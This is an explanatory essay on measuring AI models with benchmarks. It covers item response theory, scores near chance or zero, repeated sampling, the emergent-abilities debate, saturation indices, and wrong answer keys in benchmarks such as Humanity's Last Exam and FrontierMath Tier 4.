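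Researchers can also calculate a separate reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, at each ability level, as *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) does for short examinations. If ability has a variance of 1 in the population, this reliability is the information divided by the information plus 1. For the 100-item benchmark, it is 0.96 at θ = −1, 0.78 at θ = 3 and 0.58 at θ = 4. These values show that the benchmark is less precise at high ability levels, but they again depend on how widely ability varies in the chosen population. The standard error does not depend on that variation, so it is better for comparing two particular models.

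### What information can't show

Low information at an ability level can mean that the test has too few items near that difficulty, or that it has enough but they barely discriminate. Checking the items' difficulties shows which. Information doesn't show whether the items measure the wrong thing.

θ stands for ability, which Livingston defines as "the knowledge or skill (or other quality) that this test measures". When a statistician fits the two-parameter model to a mathematics benchmark, θ is whatever best explains why some AI models pass more items than others. It may be mathematical ability, but the calculation doesn't require it to be. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, likewise stresses that θ is defined by a particular statistical model and differs from an AI model's observed accuracy.

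For the same reason, information can't show that a test leaves out part of its construct. A benchmark with only algebra problems could have a small standard error at every ability level, but its developers would still be wrong to call what it measures mathematical ability.

The calculation can also overstate precision. Adding up information across items is valid only if, among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item doesn't predict success on another. If a test contained ten copies of the same question, the formula would count ten times the information of a single question, and the standard error would be about a third of its correct size. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a milder form of this dependence in one of their proof-writing tasks, where problems from the same family often share a hidden structure, so a model that can exploit it tends to solve many of them. They therefore fitted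 separate statistical models to different families.

A flaw shared by many items can even make a benchmark look more precise. Suppose that weak models can solve most of the 60 easy items, but some lose nearly all the marks because they answer in sentences. The items then separate those models sharply from the ones that follow the format, and the statistician may estimate the items' discrimination at 2 instead of 1. At θ = −1, their information would rise from 15 to 60, and the standard error of the whole benchmark would fall from 0.21 to 0.12, even though the benchmark mostly measures formatting at that level.

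This is a particular danger when developers shorten a benchmark by keeping only its most informative items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the items most informative about the median model had high discrimination and a difficulty near that model's ability. Choosing items this way saves a lot of computation, but it favors items with high discrimination whatever the cause. A developer who used it to shorten the flawed benchmark for weak models would keep the easy items that depend on formatting and drop harder ones that test mathematics.

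## What goes wrong when test-takers are too weak for the benchmark?

A model that is too weak for a benchmark scores near the floor, the lowest score the benchmark gives in practice. Models of quite different ability can all score near the floor, so a developer may conclude that they all lack an ability that some partly have. Makers of small language models often have this problem. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) tested models with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All of them scored at chance on the usual multiple-choice version of MMLU and under 3% on four popular benchmarks of mathematics and programming, so the paper's main table leaves those scores out.

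### Scores that guessing could produce

On 400 multiple-choice items with four options each, a model that guesses at random gets 100 right on average. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 8.7 items, so a guesser gets 115 or more right about 5% of the time. If an evaluator accepts a 5% risk of mistaking guessing for knowledge, a score has to reach about 29% to count as evidence of knowledge.

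A model can know some of the answers and still miss the 29% threshold. One that knows 20 answers and guesses the other 380 will get 115 right on average, and will miss the threshold in nearly half its runs. A larger number of items lowers the threshold, which is 25.6% for the 14,042 items of MMLU. Repeated testing makes it more likely that a model will pass by luck. If a developer tests 20 saved copies of a model during training, about one should pass the 29% threshold even if the model only ever guesses.

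Always giving the same answer can also push a score above or below what random guessing would produce. If "yes" is the right answer to 60% of the questions on a yes/no test, a model can score 60% by always answering "yes" or 40% by always answering "no", without reading the questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open language models, dropped the yes/no benchmark BoolQ because models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

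### Successes too rare to see

On a benchmark that asks for a working program or a complete proof, guessing rarely helps, but a weak model may score exactly zero. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of failing all 100 in a single run, which would give it the same score as a model that could never solve any. A zero on 100 tasks only shows that the average success rate is probably below 3%, because a model with a 3% success rate would still score zero about 5% of the time.

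Running the benchmark many times recovers some of what a single run misses. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this formula to study rare behavior. With p = 0.001, the chance of solving a particular task at least once is 3% after 32 attempts, 12% after 128 and 63% after 1,000. Thirty runs of the whole benchmark give a 95% chance of at least one success, but estimating p with a typical error of a tenth of its value would take about 100 successes, and therefore 1,000 runs.

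Allowing repeated attempts can narrow the gap between a small model and a large one. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the small model Tmax-9B completed 55.1% of a set of command-line tasks on a single attempt, compared with 72.8% for the larger GLM-5.2. With 32 attempts per task, Tmax-9B completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once and GLM-5.2 completed 92.0%. More than half of the original gap therefore came from tasks that Tmax-9B could do, but not reliably.

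More attempts help much less if the model has almost no chance on most of the tasks. *CAM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can write mathematical proofs that a computer program can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 5.14% of the problems on one attempt and 19.28% within 32. If every problem had the same 5.14% chance of success on each attempt, 32 attempts would have solved about 82% of them. Some attempts are repairs of earlier proofs, so they aren't independent, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The model probably has a fair chance on a minority of the problems and almost none on the rest.

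It is hard to be sure which problems a model has no chance of solving. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems on which a model had given no correct answer in 128 attempts. Another 128 attempts produced correct answers to about 19.5% of them. This can happen because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will still fail 128 times in a row 28% of the time.

Making this many attempts can take so much computation that an evaluator has to use fewer problems. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured success within as many as 10,000 attempts per problem for the Pythia family of models. To limit the computation, they used only 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, which still required over a million answers per benchmark from each saved copy of a model. The extra attempts didn't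 let them forecast from much smaller models. A reliable forecast needed results from models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation when they used up to 100 attempts per problem, and about a thirtieth when they used 10,000.

Repeated sampling is also a poor choice for multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

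### No credit for partial progress

Success is often rare because a task has many steps, a single mistake ruins the answer, and the scorer gives no partial credit. If a model completes each of 20 steps independently with the same probability, its chance of completing the whole task is that probability raised to the 20th power.

| Success rate per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
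|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 70% to 80% adds two correct steps but only about one point to the score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds another two steps and 11 points. Anyone looking only at the final scores will see a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

Multiple-choice scoring can hide progress in a similar way, because a model usually gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. A model could raise the probability of the right option from 5% to 30% and still get no credit because it gives a wrong option 40%.

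### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 this became important to a debate about whether larger models gain abilities suddenly, which would mean a dangerous ability could appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, and gave dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the scores rose sharply. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

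Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They used the same calculation as in the table above to argue that most of the jumps came from the choice of score. To test this, they took GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems and counted the wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, and the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance.

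Schaeffer and colleagues also found that on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments, because if researchers use those two scores most of the time, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. But they also re-scored the LaMDA models on tasks where multiple-choice accuracy had jumped. When they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

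Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact matching might disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models' predictions of the right answer improved while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

A later reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), gave them some support. It tracked the probability of the correct option and the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Both measures still showed a tipping point when the models' training loss (their average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. So using a smoother score does not always remove the jump.

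### Jumps that remain under better scoring

More recent work suggests both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that hadn't, and the groups were still visible under a continuous score. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually as the models got larger, although no run succeeded below a minimum size.

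Most developers can afford only one training run at each model size, so they may see a jump where the average over many runs would rise steadily. Suppose 20% of runs produce a model with a certain skill at one size, and 80% do at the next. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar jumps within single training runs. In one task, models had to continue a repeated list of digits. The probability that a model gave to the right next digit stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier parts of the text it uses, changed at the same time. Copying the later patterns into the earlier copy recovered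 most of the improvement. The researchers mainly used single prompts and models with at most 410 million parameters, so this is evidence about individual skills. A benchmark that mixes many skills could still improve smoothly.

There is also strong evidence that scores near zero can hide useful differences between models. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave weak models hints on GSM8K's word problems. Without hints, all the models trained with less than a certain amount of computation scored near zero. When the models could see half the words of a worked solution, nearly all scored above 7%, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

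The differences that appeared with hints also helped to predict unaided performance, which suggests that the hints test more than how well a model can read a solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues used another kind of hint, in which a stronger model with access to the solution influenced each word of the answer, to forecast the unaided score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation as any in their sample. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low.

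When a model scores zero, finer scoring can give early warning of a later jump if the model is improving steadily at each step of the task. If it will instead learn a crucial skill all at once, there may be nothing to detect beforehand, and the zero fairly describes what it can do now.

### Knowledge hidden by the answer format

Weak models also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Psychologists have long had this problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, but they can't yet talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in AI. They tested each of four abilities with a more demanding method and an easier one. For grammar, the demanding method was to ask the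 model which of two sentences was more correct, and the easier one was to compare the probabilities it gave to each.

The demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Guessing could explain part of this in some of the tests. A model that guesses will score about 50% when choosing between two answers but close to zero when it has to write its own. Guessing can't explain the grammar results, because it would give a score of 50% by either method.

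The usual format of multiple-choice benchmarks is demanding in this sense. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared it with a simpler format, testing 15 base models on ten benchmarks. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to follow instructions. One question asks whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the usual letter format, the model is given four labelled options and has to answer "B". In the simpler cloze format, it is given only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities it assigns to the four answers, usually adjusted for their length or for how common the words are.

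On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance in the letter format but above chance in the cloze format, so the letter format missed some of their ability to answer science questions. Strong models did better with letters. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze, which can't properly handle options such as "none of the above" and doesn't let the model compare the answers.

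Gu and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. Its letter-format score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then overtook its cloze score. The cloze score was already useful well before that. A developer who looked only at the letter score could have concluded that the model had learned nothing about MMLU's subjects from those 400 billion tokens.

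OLMES tests each model in both formats and keeps the better score. This is a sensible way to look for knowledge, but it makes some comparisons harder to interpret. Llama3-8B's published ARC-Challenge scores were 78.6% with letters and 60.2% with cloze, so a gap between two models could partly reflect the different formats behind their best scores.

A multiple-choice score well below chance is a warning that the test may not be measuring knowledge, because a model that knows nothing should still get some answers right by luck. Zhao and colleagues saw such scores when they partly reset a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture that included some MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, one group of models scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. The models near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so their scores didn't measure what they knew.

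### How Olmo 3 tests small models

*Olmo 3* used small models to decide what data to train large ones on, so it needed a test that worked for small models. It examined models across a huge range of training computation to find where each benchmark began to show differences. Its main set of benchmarks was too hard to show improvement in even the largest model used for the data experiments, which had a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* therefore made a separate set called Base Easy.

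Despite its name, Base Easy contains many of the same questions, including ones from MMLU and from benchmarks of competition mathematics and programming. The main change is in the scoring. It measures how well a model predicts a reference answer, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the reference answer) / length of the answer in bytes

A lower score is better. The answer "iron" takes four bytes. If a model gives it a probability of 1/16, the score is 4 bits divided by 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If the probability rises to 1/4, the score falls to 0.5, even if the model still gives "magma" a higher probability. This score showed progress in models with as few as 190 million parameters.

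Bits per byte can improve because a model has become more familiar with the style of the reference solutions, even if it is no better at mathematics. A model that solves a problem by a different method also gets little credit. The developers therefore checked that Base Easy ranked models in a similar order to the main benchmarks. This is reassuring, but the check requires models strong enough to get meaningful scores on both.

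Benchmarks become useful at different scales. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small experiments predict the best training data, found that results on ARC Easy were predictable at small scales, while predictable results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, required much more computation. Its benchmarks suited the model sizes it tested, and it advises choosing others for larger models.

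### Can't do it, or can't show it?

When a model scores at the floor, the easiest check is to read some of its answers and give it very easy questions in the same format. If it can't give the letter of the only color in a list of four words, its score on a science test in that format doesn't show how much science it knows. The evaluator can try the cloze format or have a person mark the answers. A model that passes the easy questions but does no better than chance on the real ones in either format probably lacks the knowledge.

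When a multiple-choice score is near chance, the evaluator can ask each question five times, shuffling the options each time. A model that guesses afresh each time will get all five right on only about one question in 1,000, so the model that knew 20 answers out of 400 would stand out clearly. This works less well if a model guesses by favoring certain wordings, because it will repeat its lucky guesses. In that case, adding more questions works better.

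If guessing is very unlikely to work, even one properly checked success shows that the model can sometimes do the task. If 30 runs of a 100-task benchmark produce no successes, the model's average success rate on those tasks is probably below 0.1%.

For tasks with many steps, the evaluator can test a series of models from weak to strong and score each step, or measure the probability each model assigns to the reference answer. If these measures rise while the benchmark score stays at zero, the models are making progress that the benchmark doesn't detect. If these measures also stay flat, the weaker models probably lack the ability, but a larger model, or the same model after more training, might still gain it suddenly.

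## What goes wrong when test-takers are too strong for the benchmark?

When models are too strong for a benchmark, they solve nearly all of its problems, so their scores end up close together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists the model's scores beside those of its main rivals. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids, all five models with a score got between 97.5% and 98.5%. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, six models got between 92.6% and 96.0%.

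These near-ties don't show that the models are equally good. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of many academic subjects, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, the lowest of the four reported scores. The exam requires somewhat different skills, so it isn't just a more precise measure of the same ability. But a developer who saw only the near-ties would have had no reason to expect a gap this large on any test.

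As scores approach the top, mistakes in the benchmark itself also account for a growing share of the failures that are left.

### Saturated, or only stuck?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more strictly than usual. A benchmark is saturated only if its scores can't reliably separate the top models and those models are also close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the top models are tied well below that score, the benchmark has stagnated.

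If five models tie at 98%, the benchmark is probably too easy for them, and their developers need harder items. A tie at 40% may instead reflect a shared weakness. If a new training method removes that weakness, the same items could separate models again. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end. Five models now score 97.5% or above on it, so it seems to have since saturated.

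Models can also tie at a middling score because the benchmark is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, partly because many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. The highest achievable score on such a benchmark is below 100%, and models may be closer to it than their scores suggest.

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the score of the best model, s₁, with the score of the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error:

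R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the expected error, and close to 0 if it is large. The study calls an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. By default, m is the square root of the number of items, so a benchmark with 10,000 items is treated as if it had 100.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on those 10,000 items and the fifth scores 90%. With m = 100, the standard error is √(0.0736/100 + 0.09/100), or about 0.040. Dividing the 0.02 gap by this error gives R = 0.49 and an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With m = 10,000, the standard error is 0.004, R is 4.9 and the index is practically zero. Changing m therefore moves the same five models on the same items from the second-highest of the study's five categories to the lowest.

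Akhtar and colleagues introduced the discount because a few benchmarks in their sample are so large that they would otherwise look unsaturated almost regardless of the scores. When they removed it, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks from least to most saturated barely changed (the correlation between the two versions was 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than any count of saturated benchmarks. Removing the discount can only lower that count, because it always makes the standard error smaller.

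Some discount is reasonable because the usual formula covers only chance variation in which items are in the test. Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt and the answer format, and adding items doesn't remove that variation. But nobody derived the square root from measurements of these effects. Running the same models under several prompts would give a better estimate of the real error.

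The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling. Scores of 10% and 8% would give the same 0.78 as scores of 92% and 90%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores, so some of the benchmarks they count as saturated may only have stagnated.

### What makes a benchmark last?

The sample was 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly ones that appear often in developers' reports or are widely cited. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. That trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of items had the most consistent effects in a regression that also included features such as language, answer format and popularity.

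The effect of the number of items is partly built into the index. If a benchmark had only 100 items, scores of 92% and 90% would give an index of 0.98 instead of 0.78. A larger test does separate models better, so this doesn't make the finding wrong, but the finding isn't independent evidence that large benchmarks stay useful over time.

Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. The study gives ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that had stayed unsaturated for a long time. ARC-AGI has since become saturated, with GPT-6 Astra scoring at least 95% on all three versions. Careful design may have delayed saturation, but the comparison can't prove it, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were generally older.

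Akhtar and colleagues also report that keeping the test questions private makes no significant difference to saturation, and their slides call the benefit of privacy a myth. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to support that conclusion. If privacy cut the chance of saturation from one half to one quarter, an average of one of the four private benchmarks would be saturated instead of two, and chance could easily hide that difference. A private test set can't stop models from becoming good at the task, but it might slow saturation, and the study has too little data to tell.

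Saturation isn't necessarily a failure, because scores near the ceiling of a valid benchmark that covers its subject properly may mean that the models have mastered the task. But it can be hard to tell mastery from familiarity with the test material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because these vulnerabilities might have been in its models' training data, OpenAI built another version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, so familiarity might not explain the whole drop. Either way, the new version showed that GPT-6 Astra still had plenty of room to improve.

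### Wrong keys

When a model can solve nearly every item in a benchmark, most of its recorded failures can come from errors in the answer key. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 200 items have wrong reference answers. A model that can solve half the items will fail about 105, and only about five of those failures will be due to the wrong reference answers. A model that can solve all but four will fail about 14, and about ten of those failures will be due to the wrong reference answers.

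Errors in the answer key can also rank a weaker model above a stronger one. If ten of a benchmark's 200 items have wrong answers in the key, a model that solves every item correctly scores 190. A weaker model that fails five of the sound items but has memorized the ten wrong answers scores 195. Near the ceiling, a gain of a few points can therefore be a sign that a model has memorized the key's errors.

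Finding wrong answer keys by hand is slow, so Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for them using patterns in models' answers. They gave 114 models about 21,000 multiple-choice items from seven benchmarks. Four test whether a model can pick the best of several responses to a request. The other three are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K.

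On a sound item, stronger models succeed more often than weaker ones. On an item with a wrong key, they tend to "fail" more often, because they are more likely to find the real answer. Land and Bikel used this difference in four steps:

1. They set aside items that can't show the pattern, mainly ones to which every model gave the same answer apart from a few models built only to score responses.
2. They estimated each model's ability from items on which better models generally do better.
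3. They fitted two curves to each item. In one, the chance of matching the key rises to 100% with ability (an upper asymptote of 1). In the other, it falls to zero.
4. They ranked the items by how much better the falling curve fits.

The falling curve fitted better for 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, not counting items with more than one acceptable answer. The simpler method of counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

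Land and Bikel relied on GPT-5.4 to judge most of these errors because reviewing about 20,000 items by hand was impractical. The model read arguments for and against each key and decided whether the key was correct. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but leaving it out of the panel hardly changed the ranking. A more serious worry is that strong models may share misconceptions. If they all make the same mistake, the method will flag a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may well agree that the key is wrong. Land and Bikel reviewed the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors accurately, though it sometimes defended a key when both answers were acceptable.

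The method also needs a wide range of models. Of the top 100 items, 98% had wrong keys when all 114 models were used, compared with 90% for 29 models and 71% for seven. A developer who has run only a few models would have to check many more false alarms.

Many wrong answer keys come from automatic rules for building a benchmark. A rule may mark a response as better because it has the required length or format, even if it contains a mistake. One preferred response about business etiquette in Japan wrongly claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors come from reusing older benchmarks without rechecking their answers. Some items have no defensible key, such as one where a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers and both responses refuse to help with violence.

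An evaluator who knows which answer keys are wrong can use them to find models that may have learned the answers. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' responses, matched 78% of the suspicious keys on the four preference benchmarks, while similar models matched 38%. Its training data, which comes from a very large collection of public preference data, may have included the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel couldn't inspect the data and don't claim to know which.

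### The hardest keys went unaudited

The 95% figure does not cover expert-level questions. Land and Bikel thought GPQA Diamond too specialized for non-experts to judge, so they treated all its answer keys as correct. The method still flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions in their data, and they counted all six as false alarms without checking whether the keys were wrong.

Treating GPQA's answer keys as correct is a reasonable default, because experts write the questions and two other experts must independently reach the same answer before a question enters the Diamond set. GPQA also includes plausible wrong options meant to mislead people outside the field. Weak models may guess at random while stronger ones choose the same tempting option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, so the models' answers alone can't show whether the key or the stronger models are wrong.

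Some of the six questions are worth rechecking. One is about which of four problems are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The answer key lists two of them, while the models that disagree mostly choose those two and one more. How common a problem must be to count seems partly a matter of opinion.

If all six answer keys were wrong, a model that solved all 165 questions correctly would score 96.4%. The best score in OpenAI's table was 96.0%. The closeness of the two scores may be a coincidence, but until specialists check those keys, nobody can say whether the last few points on GPQA Diamond measure scientific ability.

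Even with specialists, the method would work poorly on items too hard for every model in the panel. Today's best models may all choose the same wrong option on such an item, making its correct key look wrong. The method works best on items well within the strongest models' ability, where people can also most easily confirm that a key is wrong.

### Choosing questions because models fail them

When a benchmark saturates, its successors need harder questions. A quick way to get them is to collect many questions and keep only those that current models get wrong. But this also keeps nearly every question with an incorrect answer key, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong.

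Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. The table shows what remains after the developers discard every question where the models' answers match the key, assuming that no model matches a wrong key.

| Share of sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share of the benchmark with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
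| 70% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

The experts are equally careful in every row. The share of errors rises only because fewer sound questions remain as the models improve. Each new generation of benchmarks built this way therefore needs stricter checking than the last, and the questions are also getting harder to check.

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark with this kind of filter. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes an audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research. FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent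 specialists to check the official answers. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of them and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

Scale AI then ran its own check on questions from these fields and health. It estimated the error rate at 18%, or 25% under a different way of counting experts' disagreements. The audits covered only a fraction of the exam, so they don't give an error rate for mathematics or history. But even 18% is more than twice the 7.8-percentage-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

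Ríos traces the errors to the rule of keeping questions that frontier models failed. Hasty reviewing probably contributed too. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Question writers are also more likely to make mistakes on difficult questions. Auditing a sample of the questions that the developers rejected because models had answered them could show how much the rule contributed. If wrong answer keys are much rarer among those questions, the rule is a large part of the problem.

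Keeping only the questions that models fail also favors obscure facts. A model can fail a question because it requires long and difficult reasoning, or because the answer appears in only one specialist paper. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) mentions questions about translating a Palmyrene inscription from a tombstone, the number of paired tendons supported by a particular hummingbird bone, and closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew. The answer key for the hummingbird question may be correct, but a brilliant biologist who has never studied that bone could easily get the question wrong.

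Whether this is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. Knowledge of rare facts is fair to include in a test of what specialists collectively know, but it becomes what Messick called irrelevant difficulty if people read the score as a measure of reasoning. The scores of 65.0% and 57.2% come from models with tools, and searching for the right paper is another skill again. So it isn't obvious what a model has gotten better at when its score rises from 60% to 65%.

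After its audit, FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted version of the exam, according to The Decoder. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable because the vetted one leaves out many of the questions. Removing wrong answer keys raises the score a model can reach by answering correctly, but doesn't by itself address questions that are hard only because they are obscure.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

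FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. The hardest problems can take a specialist several days. Tier 4, its hardest part, began in July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them private. Most leading models scored zero. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave the best score that month as 6.3%, or three problems, while other accounts give about 5%.

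Scores rose quickly but seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, or 18 problems.

OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, so people wondered whether its models had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. The difference may be due to chance because there are so few problems, but leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern.

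The answer keys turned out to be a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records early signs of this from January 2026. On one Tier 4 problem, the automatic grader had rejected correct solutions from five OpenAI models. Another Tier 4 problem and a public problem in the easier tiers had mistakes in their wording. On the public problem, several models had correctly answered the question as written and got no credit.

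In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After people checked the flagged errors, Epoch AI released a revised benchmark on June 12. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private.

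If correct mathematics had earned no credit on any of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, a perfect solver would have scored only about 62% on the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then have been more than half of the highest achievable score, though people were comparing it with 100%.

The errors may also have misled Epoch AI about what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI used repeated attempts to estimate how much of the easier Tiers 1–3 was within reach. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, and only one of those had not been solved in any other run. The rest seemed too hard, but Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. Repeated attempts can show that a model failed a problem through bad luck, but they can't show whether it failed because the problem was too hard or because the benchmark's answer was wrong.

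In OpenAI's September table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.0% on the revised Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. On September 12, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

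A graph that runs from 5% to 97.6% would combine scores from two different tests. To see how much of the rise came from better models, Epoch AI could run the old models on the revised problems. Even without those runs, the existing scores limit how much the corrections could explain. At best, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solutions would all still count after the revision and it would also solve all 12 corrected problems, giving it 30 of 41, or 73%. So at least 24 points of GPT-6 Astra's lead over it come from better mathematics, and probably far more.

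Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models one wants to compare. Tier 4 isn't saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' index. The five models with Tier 4 scores in OpenAI's table range from 73.2% to 97.6%, which gives an index of about 0.18. Epoch AI's verdict is still right for anyone who wants to measure the next model, because a successor to GPT-6 Astra can gain at most one problem. But a company choosing between Claude Opus 5, at 73.2%, and Claude Fable 5.1 can learn something from Tier 4.

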